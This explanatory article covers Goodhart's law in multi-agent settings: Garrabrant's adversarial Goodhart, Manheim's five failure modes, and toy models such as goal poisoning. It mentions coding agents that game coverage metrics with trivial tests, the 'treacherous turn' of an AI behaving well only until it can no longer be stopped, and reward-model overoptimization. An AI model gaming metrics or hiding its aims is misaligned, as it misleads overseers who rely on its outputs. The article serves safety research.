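# How agents in multi-agent systems exploit or corrupt each other's objectives

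## Goals, metrics and what a second agent changes

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim: a person, a firm, a trading program, or a language model carrying out a list of tasks. Agents can seldom observe the thing they want when they have to choose, so they rely on a measurable proxy, such as a test score or a predicted click. A proxy that works well enough without rivals may stop working once another agent understands it. Monetary economists, psychologists, statisticians and game theorists have all studied parts of this problem. Since about 2017, researchers in AI safety (the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm) have studied versions in which several AI agents, or AI agents and people, affect one another.

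Someone buying a kettle online has a goal, G: a kettle that boils quickly and still works in five years. She can't see this on the screen, so she uses the average star rating as her metric, M (also called a "proxy"). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes this with a set of possible states, here the kettles she could end up with, and has G and M each assign a number to every state. She can't act on G, so she keeps only the states whose M reaches some threshold c. This creates selection pressure, which is how strongly a choice favours states with a high metric. She applies a little of it if she filters for "4 stars and up", and much more if she accepts only the best-rated kettle in the shop.

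A seller knows that buyers sort by stars, and he wants to sell his kettles whether or not they last. If he exploits the buyer's reliance on the rating, she is the victim (V) and he is the opponent (O). Most of the problems that star ratings can have would occur without him, though, and his effect is easier to see once those have been explained.

### Goodhart's sentence and Campbell's

The problem is usually named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to his later account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), central banks wanted to control inflation, so each chose as an intermediate target the measure of the money stock that had so far had the most stable relationship with national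 income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of this, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures that the banks had targeted. Goodhart therefore proposed a law at a conference in Sydney: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant the pressure of using the regularity to control something. He intended the remark as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation. Most people now know the law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 rewording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

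Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, proposed a similar law, which Manheim and Garrabrant think arguably came before Goodhart's. It says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. In those places, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed.

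Goodhart and Campbell both describe a measure that becomes unreliable through use. Campbell's law includes people who corrupt the measure, while Goodhart's sentence does not specify who or what makes the regularity collapse. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be real and still depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. Goodhart's own later reading is much closer to Campbell's. In *Goodhart's law* he points out that people under a target usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities, who also like to show success, may ignore manipulation they notice.

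### How a metric fails with nobody working against it

Garrabrant had sorted these failures into four mechanisms, and three of them need only one optimiser. The mildest is regressional failure: whoever selects on a noisy measure also selects noise. In the simplest model the metric is the goal plus an error that has nothing to do with it:

M = G + noise

A kettle with a spectacular rating is probably a good kettle. It has probably also had lucky reviews. If G and the noise are independent and normal (bell-shaped), and we measure everything from its average so that the means are zero, then the expected goal at a metric reading of m is

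E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the usual measure of spread. The derivation is short. Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance of G with M is just Var(G), and the variance of M is the sum of the two variances. The best straight-line prediction of G from M has a slope equal to the first divided by the second, and for normal variables the straight line is exact.

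Suppose true quality varies across kettles with a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, and review luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The fraction is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64, so a kettle that scores half a star above average is expected to be 0.32 stars better than average. With only a handful of reviews per kettle, the noise might have a standard deviation of 0.8, which would lower the fraction to 0.2 and the kettle's expected advantage to 0.1 stars.

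*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives the same formula for predicting a pupil's "true score" from an observed one. Wainer (2000), in *Kelley's Paradox*, traces the idea back to Francis Galton, who called it regression toward the mean in 1889. The relation is asymmetric, which confuses people. In the model that Lewis (2018) sets out in *CTT and Reliability*, the observed scores of everyone with a given true score average out to that true score, so the test is unbiased. But among people with a given high observed score, the average true score is lower than the observed one.

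Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, studied how this affects people who choose between estimates. The entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. All of that is error, because Var(G) is zero and the formula therefore gives an expected goal of zero whatever the estimate. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), the best-looking option is still the right one to take, and the mistake is to believe its estimate.

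That reassurance depends on extreme errors being rare. Suppose a shop sells ten thousand kettles and the highest accurate rating is 4.8, but a database fault has given ten kettles, chosen at random, a rating of 5. A buyer who asks for 4.5 or more gets a good kettle nearly every time. A buyer who asks for 4.9 or more can only get one of the ten misrated kettles, which are of average quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general pattern in terms of tails, meaning how often extreme values occur. While the goal has a heavier tail than the error, selecting harder on the metric keeps improving the expected result. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, harder selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with the expected value of the goal falling as the threshold rises.

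Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed, and that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. Measured speed predicts storm damage well on ordinary days but not in extreme winds. A fitted curve fails in the same way when terms the modeller left out because they were tiny in the data become large beyond the observed range.

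In both of those cases the chooser only selects, whereas causal failure occurs when she intervenes. A map of wind speeds used to site windmills is correct until the windmills go up and slow the wind. Similarly, a shop manager who wants a better range of kettles might email every satisfied customer to ask for a review. The ratings rise, but he still has the same kettles. Good kettles cause good ratings, so raising the ratings directly doesn't improve the range.

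Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the forms often occur together, and current examples support this. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the labels to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. In its extremal example, an agent told to maximise test coverage writes trivial tests that run every line and check nothing. In its causal example, an agent told to add unit tests writes ones that pass without the development work that normally makes tests a sign of good code. The two behaviours look nearly the same, and by the 2018 definitions both seem causal, since each agent produces the metric directly and bypasses what it was supposed to indicate.

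### When someone chooses the error

Another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of causal failure is a teacher who changes his pupils' grades. A footnote adds that this is a causal failure only if the goal at stake is the teacher's own. If he answers to a school that set the metric, and has aims of his own, changing the grades is an example of what they call adversarial Goodhart, in which a metric breaks down because an agent with different goals acts on it. If the school also rewards him for high grades, it is the cobra effect, a subtype of adversarial Goodhart. The grades change in the same way in every case, but in the adversarial cases the teacher wants them to be wrong.

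This matters because much of the single-optimiser account assumes that errors are accidental. More reviews average out accidental errors, which point in all directions, but not errors that someone has chosen to push the result his way. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models that choice. A statistician publishes a scoring rule, and the people it will score can inflate their own attributes. If the rule awards β points per unit of an attribute, and faking a units costs (c/2) × a², each person does best by faking β/c units, which inflates the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, each person fakes half a unit and gains one point. Doubling the weight to β = 4 raises the gain to four points. People therefore have the most reason to fake the attributes that the rule weights most heavily.

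In the simplest version of this model, everyone faces the same costs and fakes by the same amount, so the statistician can recover the original predictions by subtracting a constant. The faking achieves nothing, but people still bear its costs because anyone who abstained would fall behind. This correction fails when people differ in ways that the statistician can't see, a case that Hennessy and Goodhart credit to Frankel and Kartik.

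Differences of that kind can do worse than blur the metric, as the kettle numbers show. Suppose the sellers of bad kettles buy more fake praise than the sellers of good ones, since they have more to hide. For every star by which true quality falls short of the average, a seller adds k stars of rating beyond what the average seller adds. The metric is now M = (1 − k) × G + noise, and the fraction in the formula becomes

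(1 − k) × Var(G) / ((1 − k)² × Var(G) + Var(noise))

At k = 0 the value is 0.64, as before. At k = 1 it is zero, and the stars carry no information. At k = 1.5 it is about −0.62, so a kettle rated half a star above average is, in expectation, 0.31 stars worse than average, and a buyer who picks the best-rated kettle does worse than one who picks at random. The variance of the noise has not changed. Sellers would have to be quite determined to reach k = 1.5, but the regressional model with independent noise cannot produce a negative value however large the noise gets.

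### Three things to tamper with

Buying fake reviews is only one of the seller's possibilities, and the others call for different defences.

A manufacturer can change the options available to a buyer who relies on ratings to judge how long a kettle will last. He designs a kettle that pleases people during the month when they write reviews but burns out in its third year. The reviews are sincere and the rating measures what it always did, but it is a bad guide to this kettle's lifespan. Goal poisoning and optimisation theft, two forms of attack with their own models, also work by changing the options.

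A kettle maker can also leave the kettle alone and falsify the evidence about it, by paying for praise from people who never owned one or persuading the shop to take down reviews that mention smoke. When the victim is a learning system, the evidence includes its training data, the past cases from which it works out what predicts what. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the training data are clean, and the manipulation comes later, in the cases to which the statistician applies the finished rule. That manipulation can change either the option being judged or the evidence about it. Their algebra is the same whether a borrower rearranges his accounts to look better, which alters the option, or forges a payslip, which falsifies the evidence.

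A seller can also tamper with the objective itself. Suppose a buyer asks a shopping program to find the best-rated kettle, and the seller's firm runs the program. The firm can replace "best-rated" with "most profitable for us". The program will then search as thoroughly as before, using accurate data, but for a goal the buyer didn't choose.

Honest and complete reviews would eliminate the fake praise. They wouldn't help with the kettle that burns out in year three, because the buyer needs a different metric for that, such as repair records. With the rewritten program, they would only help the seller find his most profitable kettle sooner.

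## 2017-2019: from adversarial Goodhart to five multi-agent failure modes

What the kettle seller does is called adversarial Goodhart. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety), introduced the name at the end of December 2017 in a forum post describing four kinds of Goodhart failure. He explained that the fourth, adversarial kind arises because optimising a proxy gives others a reason to tie their own goals to it.

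His model gives that second agent its own goal, G_O, which competes with G because both depend on the same limited resources. If the second agent knows that the first will pick a state with a high M, it gains by making high-M states also have a high G_O. Since the goals compete, those states will then tend to have a low G. Garrabrant's everyday example was an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height because professional teams look for tall players.

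An opponent only has to manipulate the few states with extreme values of the metric M, which Garrabrant noted is easier than manipulating all of them. If a buyer looks only at the ten best-rated kettles out of ten thousand, for example, a seller can leave the other 9,990 ratings accurate. Someone who checked all the shop's ratings against laboratory tests would then find them almost entirely accurate.

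The category was broad from the start. It included people who learn how an employer chooses between candidates and tailor their behaviour to that measure. It also included the "treacherous turn", a hypothetical in which an AI system behaves well while humans can still stop it, then pursues its own aims. In that case, the humans want permanent good behaviour, but their metric is good behaviour during training, when the system is too weak to take over.

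Garrabrant admitted that he knew little about how to avoid any of this. One of his two suggestions was to keep the proxy secret, like an employer who won't tell staff what she measures. He thought this might work against ordinary adversaries but probably not against superintelligent ones.

His other suggestion was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to tamper. Suppose someone wants to get to Mars and searches through complicated plans for one that seems likely to succeed. An adversary could propose a plan that reaches Mars but also does something terrible. If the searcher instead wants only the fastest route, any plan with unwanted extras should lose to the same plan without them. Garrabrant stressed that this was the only idea he had and not a good plan. The fastest route to Mars probably involves acceleration that would kill the passengers,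 so the searcher would avoid adversarial failure but encounter extremal failure.

### When the regulator pays for the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant gave the category more structure in March 2018. In MIRI's announcement of their work, *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credits David Manheim with helping to write up his taxonomy, which he still describes as "(at least) four different mechanisms". Their paper divides adversarial failures according to whether the "regulator", the party that sets a metric and then selects or rewards by it, has changed what the other agent wants.

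In adversarial misalignment, the agent knows that the regulator will select on the metric and, on its own initiative, applies its own selection in response. It can push the system to extremes where the metric fails, add to the ordinary noise, or intervene to change the effect of the regulator's choice. Manheim and Garrabrant name their formula for this case after Campbell's law. In it, the agent picks its own metric after seeing the regulator's.

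In a cobra effect, the regulator has offered a reward. If the agent's original goal was G_A, its new goal is

G_A′ = G_A + M_R

where M_R is the regulator's metric. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about colonial India. British authorities paid for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect the money, and India ended up with more of them than before.

Suppose the reward for a dead cobra is 10 rupees, catching a wild one costs 8 rupees in time and danger, and breeding one costs 3. Without the reward, hunting loses 8 rupees and breeding loses 3, so people have no reason to do either. With the reward, hunting gains 2 rupees and breeding gains 7. Counting dead cobras was a fair way to measure progress as long as they all came from the wild, but the authorities hadn't considered breeding, and their reward gave people a reason to try it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the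 normal cobra effect, in which the agent raises the metric by changing the causal structure behind it, for instance through a cause that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant.

In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent selects more strongly for high scores but does nothing to change the scores themselves. For example, a shop owner who wants reliable stock pays her purchasing manager a bonus based on the average rating of the kettles he orders. He used to order well-rated kettles from suppliers he trusted, but now he searches the wholesale catalogue for the highest ratings. He fakes no reviews, but he ends up ordering more kettles whose high ratings come from luck or a database error.

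Both effects have the same equation because the equation describes the reward, not how the agent responds to it. To tell them apart, the regulator has to find out whether the agent tampered with anything.

It can also be hard to tell whether the regulator has offered a reward at all. A reader commenting on Garrabrant's forum announcement, *New paper expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy* (2018), described a grant-maker who wants practical applications and so favours proposals that promise them. The researchers care only about theory, so they write about applications in their proposals and carry on with the theory. The reader considered this adversarial misalignment, which makes sense if the researchers always wanted money for theory and learned what to write. But a grant is also a reward for promising applications, and on that view this is a cobra effect. Selecting on a metric likewise rewards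 agents for raising it whenever they care about being chosen.

### Agents without a regulator

Manheim left the adversarial cases out of his next post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). He returned to them that September in a draft list, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* (2018), where he complained that his paper with Garrabrant "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". That framing doesn't fit cases like fishing fleets, which can ruin each other without any of them setting a metric for the rest. He wanted the new list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps, but said he wasn't sure it was either.

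Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, developed the list into a classification with toy models. He defined a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances behaves in a way that harms its own outcome, because of what one or more other agents do. Nobody has to intend the harm, and the wider system can keep working. The definition excludes losses that don't come from the agent's own mistake, such as the theft of a new kettle from a buyer's doorstep. It would cover a buyer who orders a bad kettle because of fake reviews, since her own choice harms her.

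Manheim used poker to explain why he thought such failures were partly unavoidable. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and everyone shares five more that the dealer reveals in stages. If nobody bets, the number of possible deals for P players is

52! / ((52 − 2P − 5)! × 2^P × 5!)

This comes to about 2.8 × 10^12 for two players, 2.5 × 10^15 for three and 2.1 × 10^18 for four. (Manheim's formula has 2P where it should have 2^P. This makes no difference for two players, but it raises his figures for three and four to 3.3 × 10^15 and 4.1 × 10^18. His argument survives the correction.)

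Betting makes the game even larger. Manheim cites an estimate by Billings and colleagues that puts the size of a two-player game with limited betting at around 10^18, roughly the same as a four-player game without betting.

A player also has to estimate from each bet which cards her opponent probably holds, allowing for bluffs and for "slow play", in which someone with a strong hand bets low to draw more money from the others. Then she chooses her own bet, knowing that the others will interpret it too. Each step requires a model of how the other players decide, including how they model her, and she would have to run it for every possible combination of hands at each decision. Nobody can do this exactly except in very small games, so people and programs simplify.

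Most of the world is more complicated than poker and has less rigid rules. Machine learning works because a system can approximate most relationships without seeing every case, but the approximation tends to be least accurate for cases far from those it learned from. When several agents optimise, they push the world towards such unfamiliar cases. Manheim also cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and infers from it that a controller with a model simpler than the system will control it imperfectly. Many learning systems have no explicit model of other agents. They treat the others' behaviour as noise, or their designers assume that no adversary exists. Manheim counts both as very crude models of the opponent.

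This is a good argument that models of opponents are approximate, but an approximate model isn't always exploitable. In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A player who follows it doesn't need to model her opponent, though she may win less from weak players. The guarantee fails when there are three or more players, or two who can both gain or both lose. Most of the situations that worry Manheim are like that, so his conclusion is plausible for them. The argument doesn't establish how often an opponent will find a weakness or how much the victim will lose.

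### The five modes, and how their borders moved

Manheim's five modes kept nearly the same names between the forum list and the paper, but some of the definitions changed.

| Mode | Manheim's 2018 list | Manheim's 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | One agent changes the system in a way that another didn't anticipate and so causes a single-agent failure for it | Several agents change the system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate, with the same result |
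| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals may be compatible | The same |
| Adversarial misalignment (in 2019 also "adversarial optimization") | The victim doesn't fully understand how the opponent can influence the system. The opponent picks cases in which the victim's model does badly, or which help the opponent | The same, with the exploitation of quirks in the victim's goal function added |
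| Input spoofing and filtering | The opponent puts false evidence into the victim's training data, or filters the evidence it gets | The same |
| Goal co-option | The opponent modifies the victim's reward function, or manipulates variables missing from the victim's model. Exploiting quirks in the goal function belongs here | The opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses this to change what the victim does |

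The last three modes match what the kettle seller can do. He can change which kettles are on offer, falsify the evidence about them, or rewrite the shopping program's objective.

The largest change concerns an attacker who finds a quirk in the victim's goal function and uses it to make the victim optimise for something else. In 2018 Manheim listed this under goal co-option, with Campbell's law as the example. In 2019 the same example appeared under adversarial optimisation. The earlier definition of co-option covered any manipulation of variables that the victim's model left out, which an outsider can do without access to the victim's system. The later definition requires control over something the victim runs on or relies on. Separating the two kinds of attack is an improvement because they need different defences. Better computer security can keep an intruder away from a reward function,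 but it won't stop a manufacturer from designing a kettle that does well in reviews and then burns out.

The cobra effect was half of the adversarial category in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, but it isn't one of the five modes. Instead, after his list, Manheim discusses agents that pay others to behave in certain ways, and he treats such payments as a possible cause or aggravator of any of the modes. He says the same about differences in speed, since a slow agent is easier to exploit. His view of payments seems right, because a bonus can lead a purchasing manager to order misrated kettles, forge ratings or tamper with the shop's software, which are otherwise very different failures.

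### Failing without an enemy

Accidental steering and coordination failure don't need an opponent. Manheim gives two toy models of each.

In his first model of accidental steering, the metric tracks the goal up to a threshold a and then reverses:

M = G, where M ≤ a

M = M(a) − G, where M > a

M(a) is the metric's value at the threshold, which is a, so beyond the threshold G = a − M. Each agent can raise the metric by less than a, but their combined contributions exceed a. Suppose three farmers share a field and judge their work by how many sacks of fertiliser the field has received. Up to a = 10 sacks, more fertiliser means a bigger harvest. Each farmer adds 4 sacks. M and G are both 4 after the first farmer and 8 after the second. The third farmer brings M to 12 and G to 10 − 12 = −2, because the fertiliser has burned the crop. None of the farmers could have done this alone, because 4 sacks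 is below the threshold.

A designer might respond by making each agent less ambitious, for example by using a quantilizer, which picks at random from its best-scoring options instead of always taking the best one. Manheim thinks that methods like this can prevent accidental overoptimisation, but that they don't defend against exploitative agents or failures that come from interaction. Interaction can still cause failure in the field example. If each farmer adds 3 sacks instead of 4, three farmers reach a safe total of 9, but a fourth who also adds 3 brings it to 12. An exploitative opponent who knows that the victim picks at random from the top tenth of its options can try to fill that tenth.

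The second model separates what the agents can see. Agent i controls and observes only its own variable, x_i, but everyone's goal depends on the total:

M_i = x_i

G_i = a + Σx_i, where Σx_i ≤ T

G_i = a − Σx_i, where Σx_i > T

T is a catastrophic threshold. Manheim's example is overfishing, in which each group sees only its local fish, but the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large. If four villages each catch 2 units, with a = 5 and T = 10, the total is 8 and the goal is 13. If two villages raise their catch to 3, the total rises to 10 and the goal to 15. When a third does the same, the total reaches 11 and the goal drops to −6. Like the first two, the third village sees only that its own catch has risen from 2 to 3. The villages in this model are collaborating, but they lack information about the total.

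Manheim acknowledges that real fishing communities are usually more selfish than that. He also cites Smaldino and McElreath's work on scientific research, where academics competing on the same measures find new ways to weaken their statistical methods. Rigour declines overall, though no single academic needs to intend it.

Coordination failure is about waste. In Manheim's model, several agents have limited funds and compete for a fixed resource. Each spends part of its funds on bidding and the rest on using what it wins. Agent i's share is its bid divided by all the bids:

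R_i = c_i / Σc_i

Bidding only moves the resource between agents, who create value by using it. The outcome each agent wants depends on how well all of them use it. Manheim compares this to science funding, where different projects may benefit everyone, but writing grant applications takes time that researchers could have spent on research.

He leaves open how much value each agent creates, so this example uses assumed values. Two laboratories each have 10 months of staff time, and a laboratory's output is its share of the equipment multiplied by the months it has left after bidding. Each values both outputs but counts its own twice. If both make the same tiny bid, each gets half the equipment and produces almost 5, which makes the arrangement worth almost 2 × 5 + 5 = 15 to each. Either one could then gain by bidding a little more than the other. The bids are stable when both reach 2 months,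 because neither laboratory can then do better by changing its bid alone. Each still gets half the equipment, but bidding has used a fifth of its time, so it produces only 4 and the arrangement is worth 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 to it.

If each laboratory valued the two outputs equally, raising a bid would reduce the total without benefiting the bidder, and two laboratories that understood this would bid as little as possible. In Manheim's other model of contention, agents with identical goals overspend because they don't coordinate. With the output function used here, that can happen only if they misunderstand each other or the contest. Telling them about each other's goals would then help, but it wouldn't help laboratories that prefer their own work.

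Manheim goes further and writes that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", citing a 1973 paper by Allan Gibbard. That is too strong, because Gibbard's theorem is that voting schemes with at least three possible outcomes are open to strategic manipulation unless one voter decides everything. It doesn't rule out two laboratories agreeing to stop outbidding each other. Manheim himself cites Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, which he summarises as showing that coordination is possible when people notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism.

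### Is this a new subject?

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected that Garrabrant's "adversarial" category was too broad to be very useful. It also noted that he defined the regressional and extremal kinds statistically but the adversarial kind by who was involved. When categories rest on different principles, it is hard to show that they don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post still more or less accepted the mixture, on the grounds that no single formalism was likely to fit.

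The complaint about breadth came with a proposal to divide the category by how someone who delegates a task can get the incentives wrong. The reward may favor an outcome the delegator didn't want, or it may favor the right outcome but poorly reward the steps towards it. The post illustrates the second problem with a tax of 10% on incomes up to some limit and 15% on the whole income above it. With a limit of 50,000, someone who earns exactly that keeps 45,000, while someone who earns one unit more keeps about 42,500 and would have to earn nearly 53,000 to catch up. The post also describes a learning agent in a room whose trial ended without penalty if it walked out of bounds. Rewards were hard to earn and penalties were common, so it learned to leave as quickly as possible. A third possibility is that the agent may corrupt the information that the delegator relies on, as executives do when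 they inflate the earnings that determine their bonuses.

All of these are principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ. In his reply, Manheim agreed that many multi-agent failures are of this type, but not all. The exceptions include cases where several agents deplete a common resource, or where one agent directly corrupts another that was never working for it. He added that every multi-agent failure is really a single-agent failure, set off by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, the opponent in the adversarial category causes one of the other three statistical mechanisms rather than a fourth.

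This reply answers the complaint about mixed definitions fairly well. Fake reviews break the link between rating and quality in the same way as a manager who floods his own shop with requests for praise, and only the person intervening differs. But the reply doesn't fit Manheim's own model of contention, which contains goals, bids and shares but no metric. In the worked example, both laboratories lose even though each pursues exactly what it wants and understands the contest perfectly. No proxy has failed, so none of the single-agent mechanisms applies.

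A reader of Manheim's forum summary of the paper also argued that most of the modes already had names. Accidental steering seemed new to the reader, but coordination failures looked like a large prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Adversarial misalignment looked like a principal-agent problem, with spoofing and goal co-option as special cases. The reader is right about the special cases under Manheim's definitions. A victim who falls for forged evidence has an incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system, which is how Manheim describes adversarial misalignment. The modes are still useful if they help a defender decide where to look, but they overlap, which Manheim had hoped in 2018 to avoid.

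The same reader asked what any of this added to game theory. Manheim's summary had argued that game theory makes two assumptions that are impossible in practice: that agents are ideally rational, and that they have common knowledge of each other's objectives, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Theorists can relax the second assumption by letting players be uncertain about each other within a specified set of possibilities. In Manheim's view this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the possibilities, and an opponent's real aim may not be among them.

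The reader's counterexample was overfishing, which can happen even if everyone knows exactly what the consequences will be. Suppose an extra fish is worth 1 to the village that catches it but reduces the future catch of each of four villages, including that one, by 0.4. The village makes a net gain of 0.6 while the four together lose 0.6, so each village has a reason to keep fishing. Game theory handles this case well, and the remedy is an enforceable quota. Manheim's villages share a goal but can't see the total, so they need someone to count the fish. Both problems can empty the sea, so the outcome alone doesn't show which one the villages had.

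Manheim acknowledged that public policy, law, economics, evolutionary theory and several other fields had worked on these questions, but he worried that tracing all the connections would be a very large project and might not be useful. The reader thought that about twenty literature reviews would provide most of the benefit.

### How complete is the list?

By 2019 Manheim was more confident about his list and called it "conceptually complete", but he noted some limits. His examples mostly involve two parties, or several agents that are each harmless alone. They leave out agents that manipulate others indirectly and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system. He acknowledged that larger numbers of agents might produce more specific kinds of failure. The list also excludes biased training data and other faults that don't directly involve over-optimizing a metric.

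It leaves out feedback loops in which a system helps produce the data that seem to show it is right. In an example Manheim takes from Cathy O'Neil, a program predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations, so the police send more officers there, who find more crime. Those figures then go back into the program and seem to confirm its prediction. Manheim expects such loops to be especially hard to notice when several systems interact, because it is hard to tell which effects each system caused.

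Given these exceptions, "conceptually complete" can only mean that the five modes describe what may go wrong between one agent and whatever directly affects it. The list is still useful for longer chains if someone examines each link. Suppose a forger spoofs a review site's inputs, and the site unknowingly passes the false evidence on to a shopping program that trusts its honest summary. The list has a label for each step, but it doesn't help predict whether the error will grow or fade as more programs rely on one another.

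Indirect manipulation is harder to fit into the five modes. Suppose a seller posts obviously fake praise under a rival's kettle so that the shop concludes the rival has cheated and removes the listing. The shop is a victim of input spoofing, and it harms itself by dropping a good product. The rival is the target, but she hasn't changed her behavior or done anything wrong. Under Manheim's definition, her loss of business isn't a multi-agent failure on her part, and none of the five modes describes what happened to her.

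## Goal poisoning and optimisation theft, worked through

Manheim gives two toy models of adversarial misalignment between a victim, V, and an opponent, O. In goal poisoning, O steers V towards cases where V's metric is a bad guide to V's goal. In optimisation theft, O arranges the options so that V's own selection also promotes O's goal. In both models, O influences which options reach V but does not falsify V's readings. Manheim states each model in a few lines of algebra without numbers, so the numbers below are new calculations from his equations, except for some averages taken from a statistical table.

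### Goal poisoning

V wants some quantity x to be high, and O wants it to be low. V can't see x. It sees a reading, X, which is x plus noise, and the amount of noise depends on a feature y that O can see and V can't:

G_V = x

G_O = −x

M_V = X, where X is normal with mean x and variance σ²(y)

M_O = (X, y)

For kettles, x could be lifespan, X the average star rating and y how recently the shop listed the kettle. A manufacturer who depends on replacement sales wants short lifespans. If he relaunches his kettles under new names every few months, no listing gets more than a handful of reviews, so the ratings are noisy even though every review is genuine.

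Suppose x has mean zero and variance 1 across the options, and V takes the option with the highest X out of ten. If the noise also has variance 1, X has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, according to a table from the University of Washington, so the highest X averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Half the variance in X comes from x, so by the formula for regressional failure, the x of the option V takes averages half of that, or 1.09.

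Now O raises the noise variance to 9. X has variance 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so V's best reading averages 4.87. Only a tenth of the variance comes from x, and V gets 0.49. For any noise variance s², the two averages are

best reading = 1.54 × √(1 + s²)

goal achieved = 1.54 / √(1 + s²)

The product of V's best reading and what V gets is always 2.37, so whenever O doubles the reading by adding noise, it halves what V gets. An option can win through a high x or through luck. Wider noise raises the winning reading because the luckiest option gets a larger boost, but it also makes luck more likely to decide the winner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as optimisation power being split between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. In the noisy menu, nine-tenths of it goes to the noise.

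That work, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied a procedure much like V's: a language model writes several answers, a learned "reward model" scores them, and the highest-scoring answer wins. A second, fixed reward model stood in for what people really want. As selection on the learned score became stronger, the score from the fixed model rose and then fell. Independent normal noise in the learned score can't cause the fall, because a higher learned score would then always mean a higher expected value for the goal. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal failure. It leaves out adversarial failure on the grounds that the models were too weak to manipulate their metric.

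*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a rising proxy strictly lowers the true reward. Goal poisoning doesn't fit that definition, because at any fixed level of noise V still does best by taking the highest reading, and does better with more options. The reading and the goal move in opposite directions only when O changes the noise. A victim that tests its method by selecting from more options will therefore see its results improve and have no reason to suspect anything.

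V could also search harder, but with a noise variance of 9 it would need about 2,000 options to get back to the 1.09 it got from ten. Two economic models suggest that competition between sellers needn't help. In Spiegler's (2006) *Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations*, firms compete for a consumer who can't grasp complicated prices and judges them by sampling. When competition increases, the firms put more effort into confusing the consumer instead of cutting prices. Laibson and Gabaix (2004), in *Competition and Consumer Confusion*, find that noisy product evaluations let firms keep high mark-ups even in very competitive markets. The sellers in these models only want profit, so they can have reason to create noise without wanting the buyer to do badly.

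### If the victim knows about the noise

A victim that knew y would discount each reading by the noise behind it, and compare

X / (1 + σ²(y))

instead of X. An option that reads 5 with a noise variance of 9 is worth 0.5 on average, and one that reads 2 with a noise variance of 1 is worth 1. V should take the lower reading. In a menu of five options with noise variance 1 and five with noise variance 9, V gets about 0.56 by taking the highest raw reading and about 0.87 by taking the highest discounted one.

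If all ten options have a noise variance of 9, discounting doesn't change their order, so V still picks the same option and gets 0.49. But V no longer expects a reading of 4.87 to yield 4.87, so it can refuse to pay much for the option or choose a guaranteed 1 elsewhere.

Manheim has O select for both large y and small X. These aims conflict when V has other offers, because V ignores low readings. O then does best with an option that reads just above the best rival offer. Suppose that rival offer reads 2.18 with a noise variance of 1, so it is worth 1.09 on average. If O offers an option that reads 2.2 with a noise variance of 9, V takes it and gets 0.22 on average.

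Noise helps O in this way only while readings are above average. If V has to accept an offer that reads −2, it can expect −1 when the noise variance is 1, but −0.2 when it is 9. In that case O would prefer V's reading to be accurate. Manheim's recipe of large y and small X is therefore right only for a victim that has good offers to choose from.

V may also suspect noise without being able to measure it. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) includes a model of a firm that secretly sets the noise in its disclosures, while the market prices the firm based on how much noise it believes there is. The secrecy is costly for the firm, which may have to spend heavily on certification.

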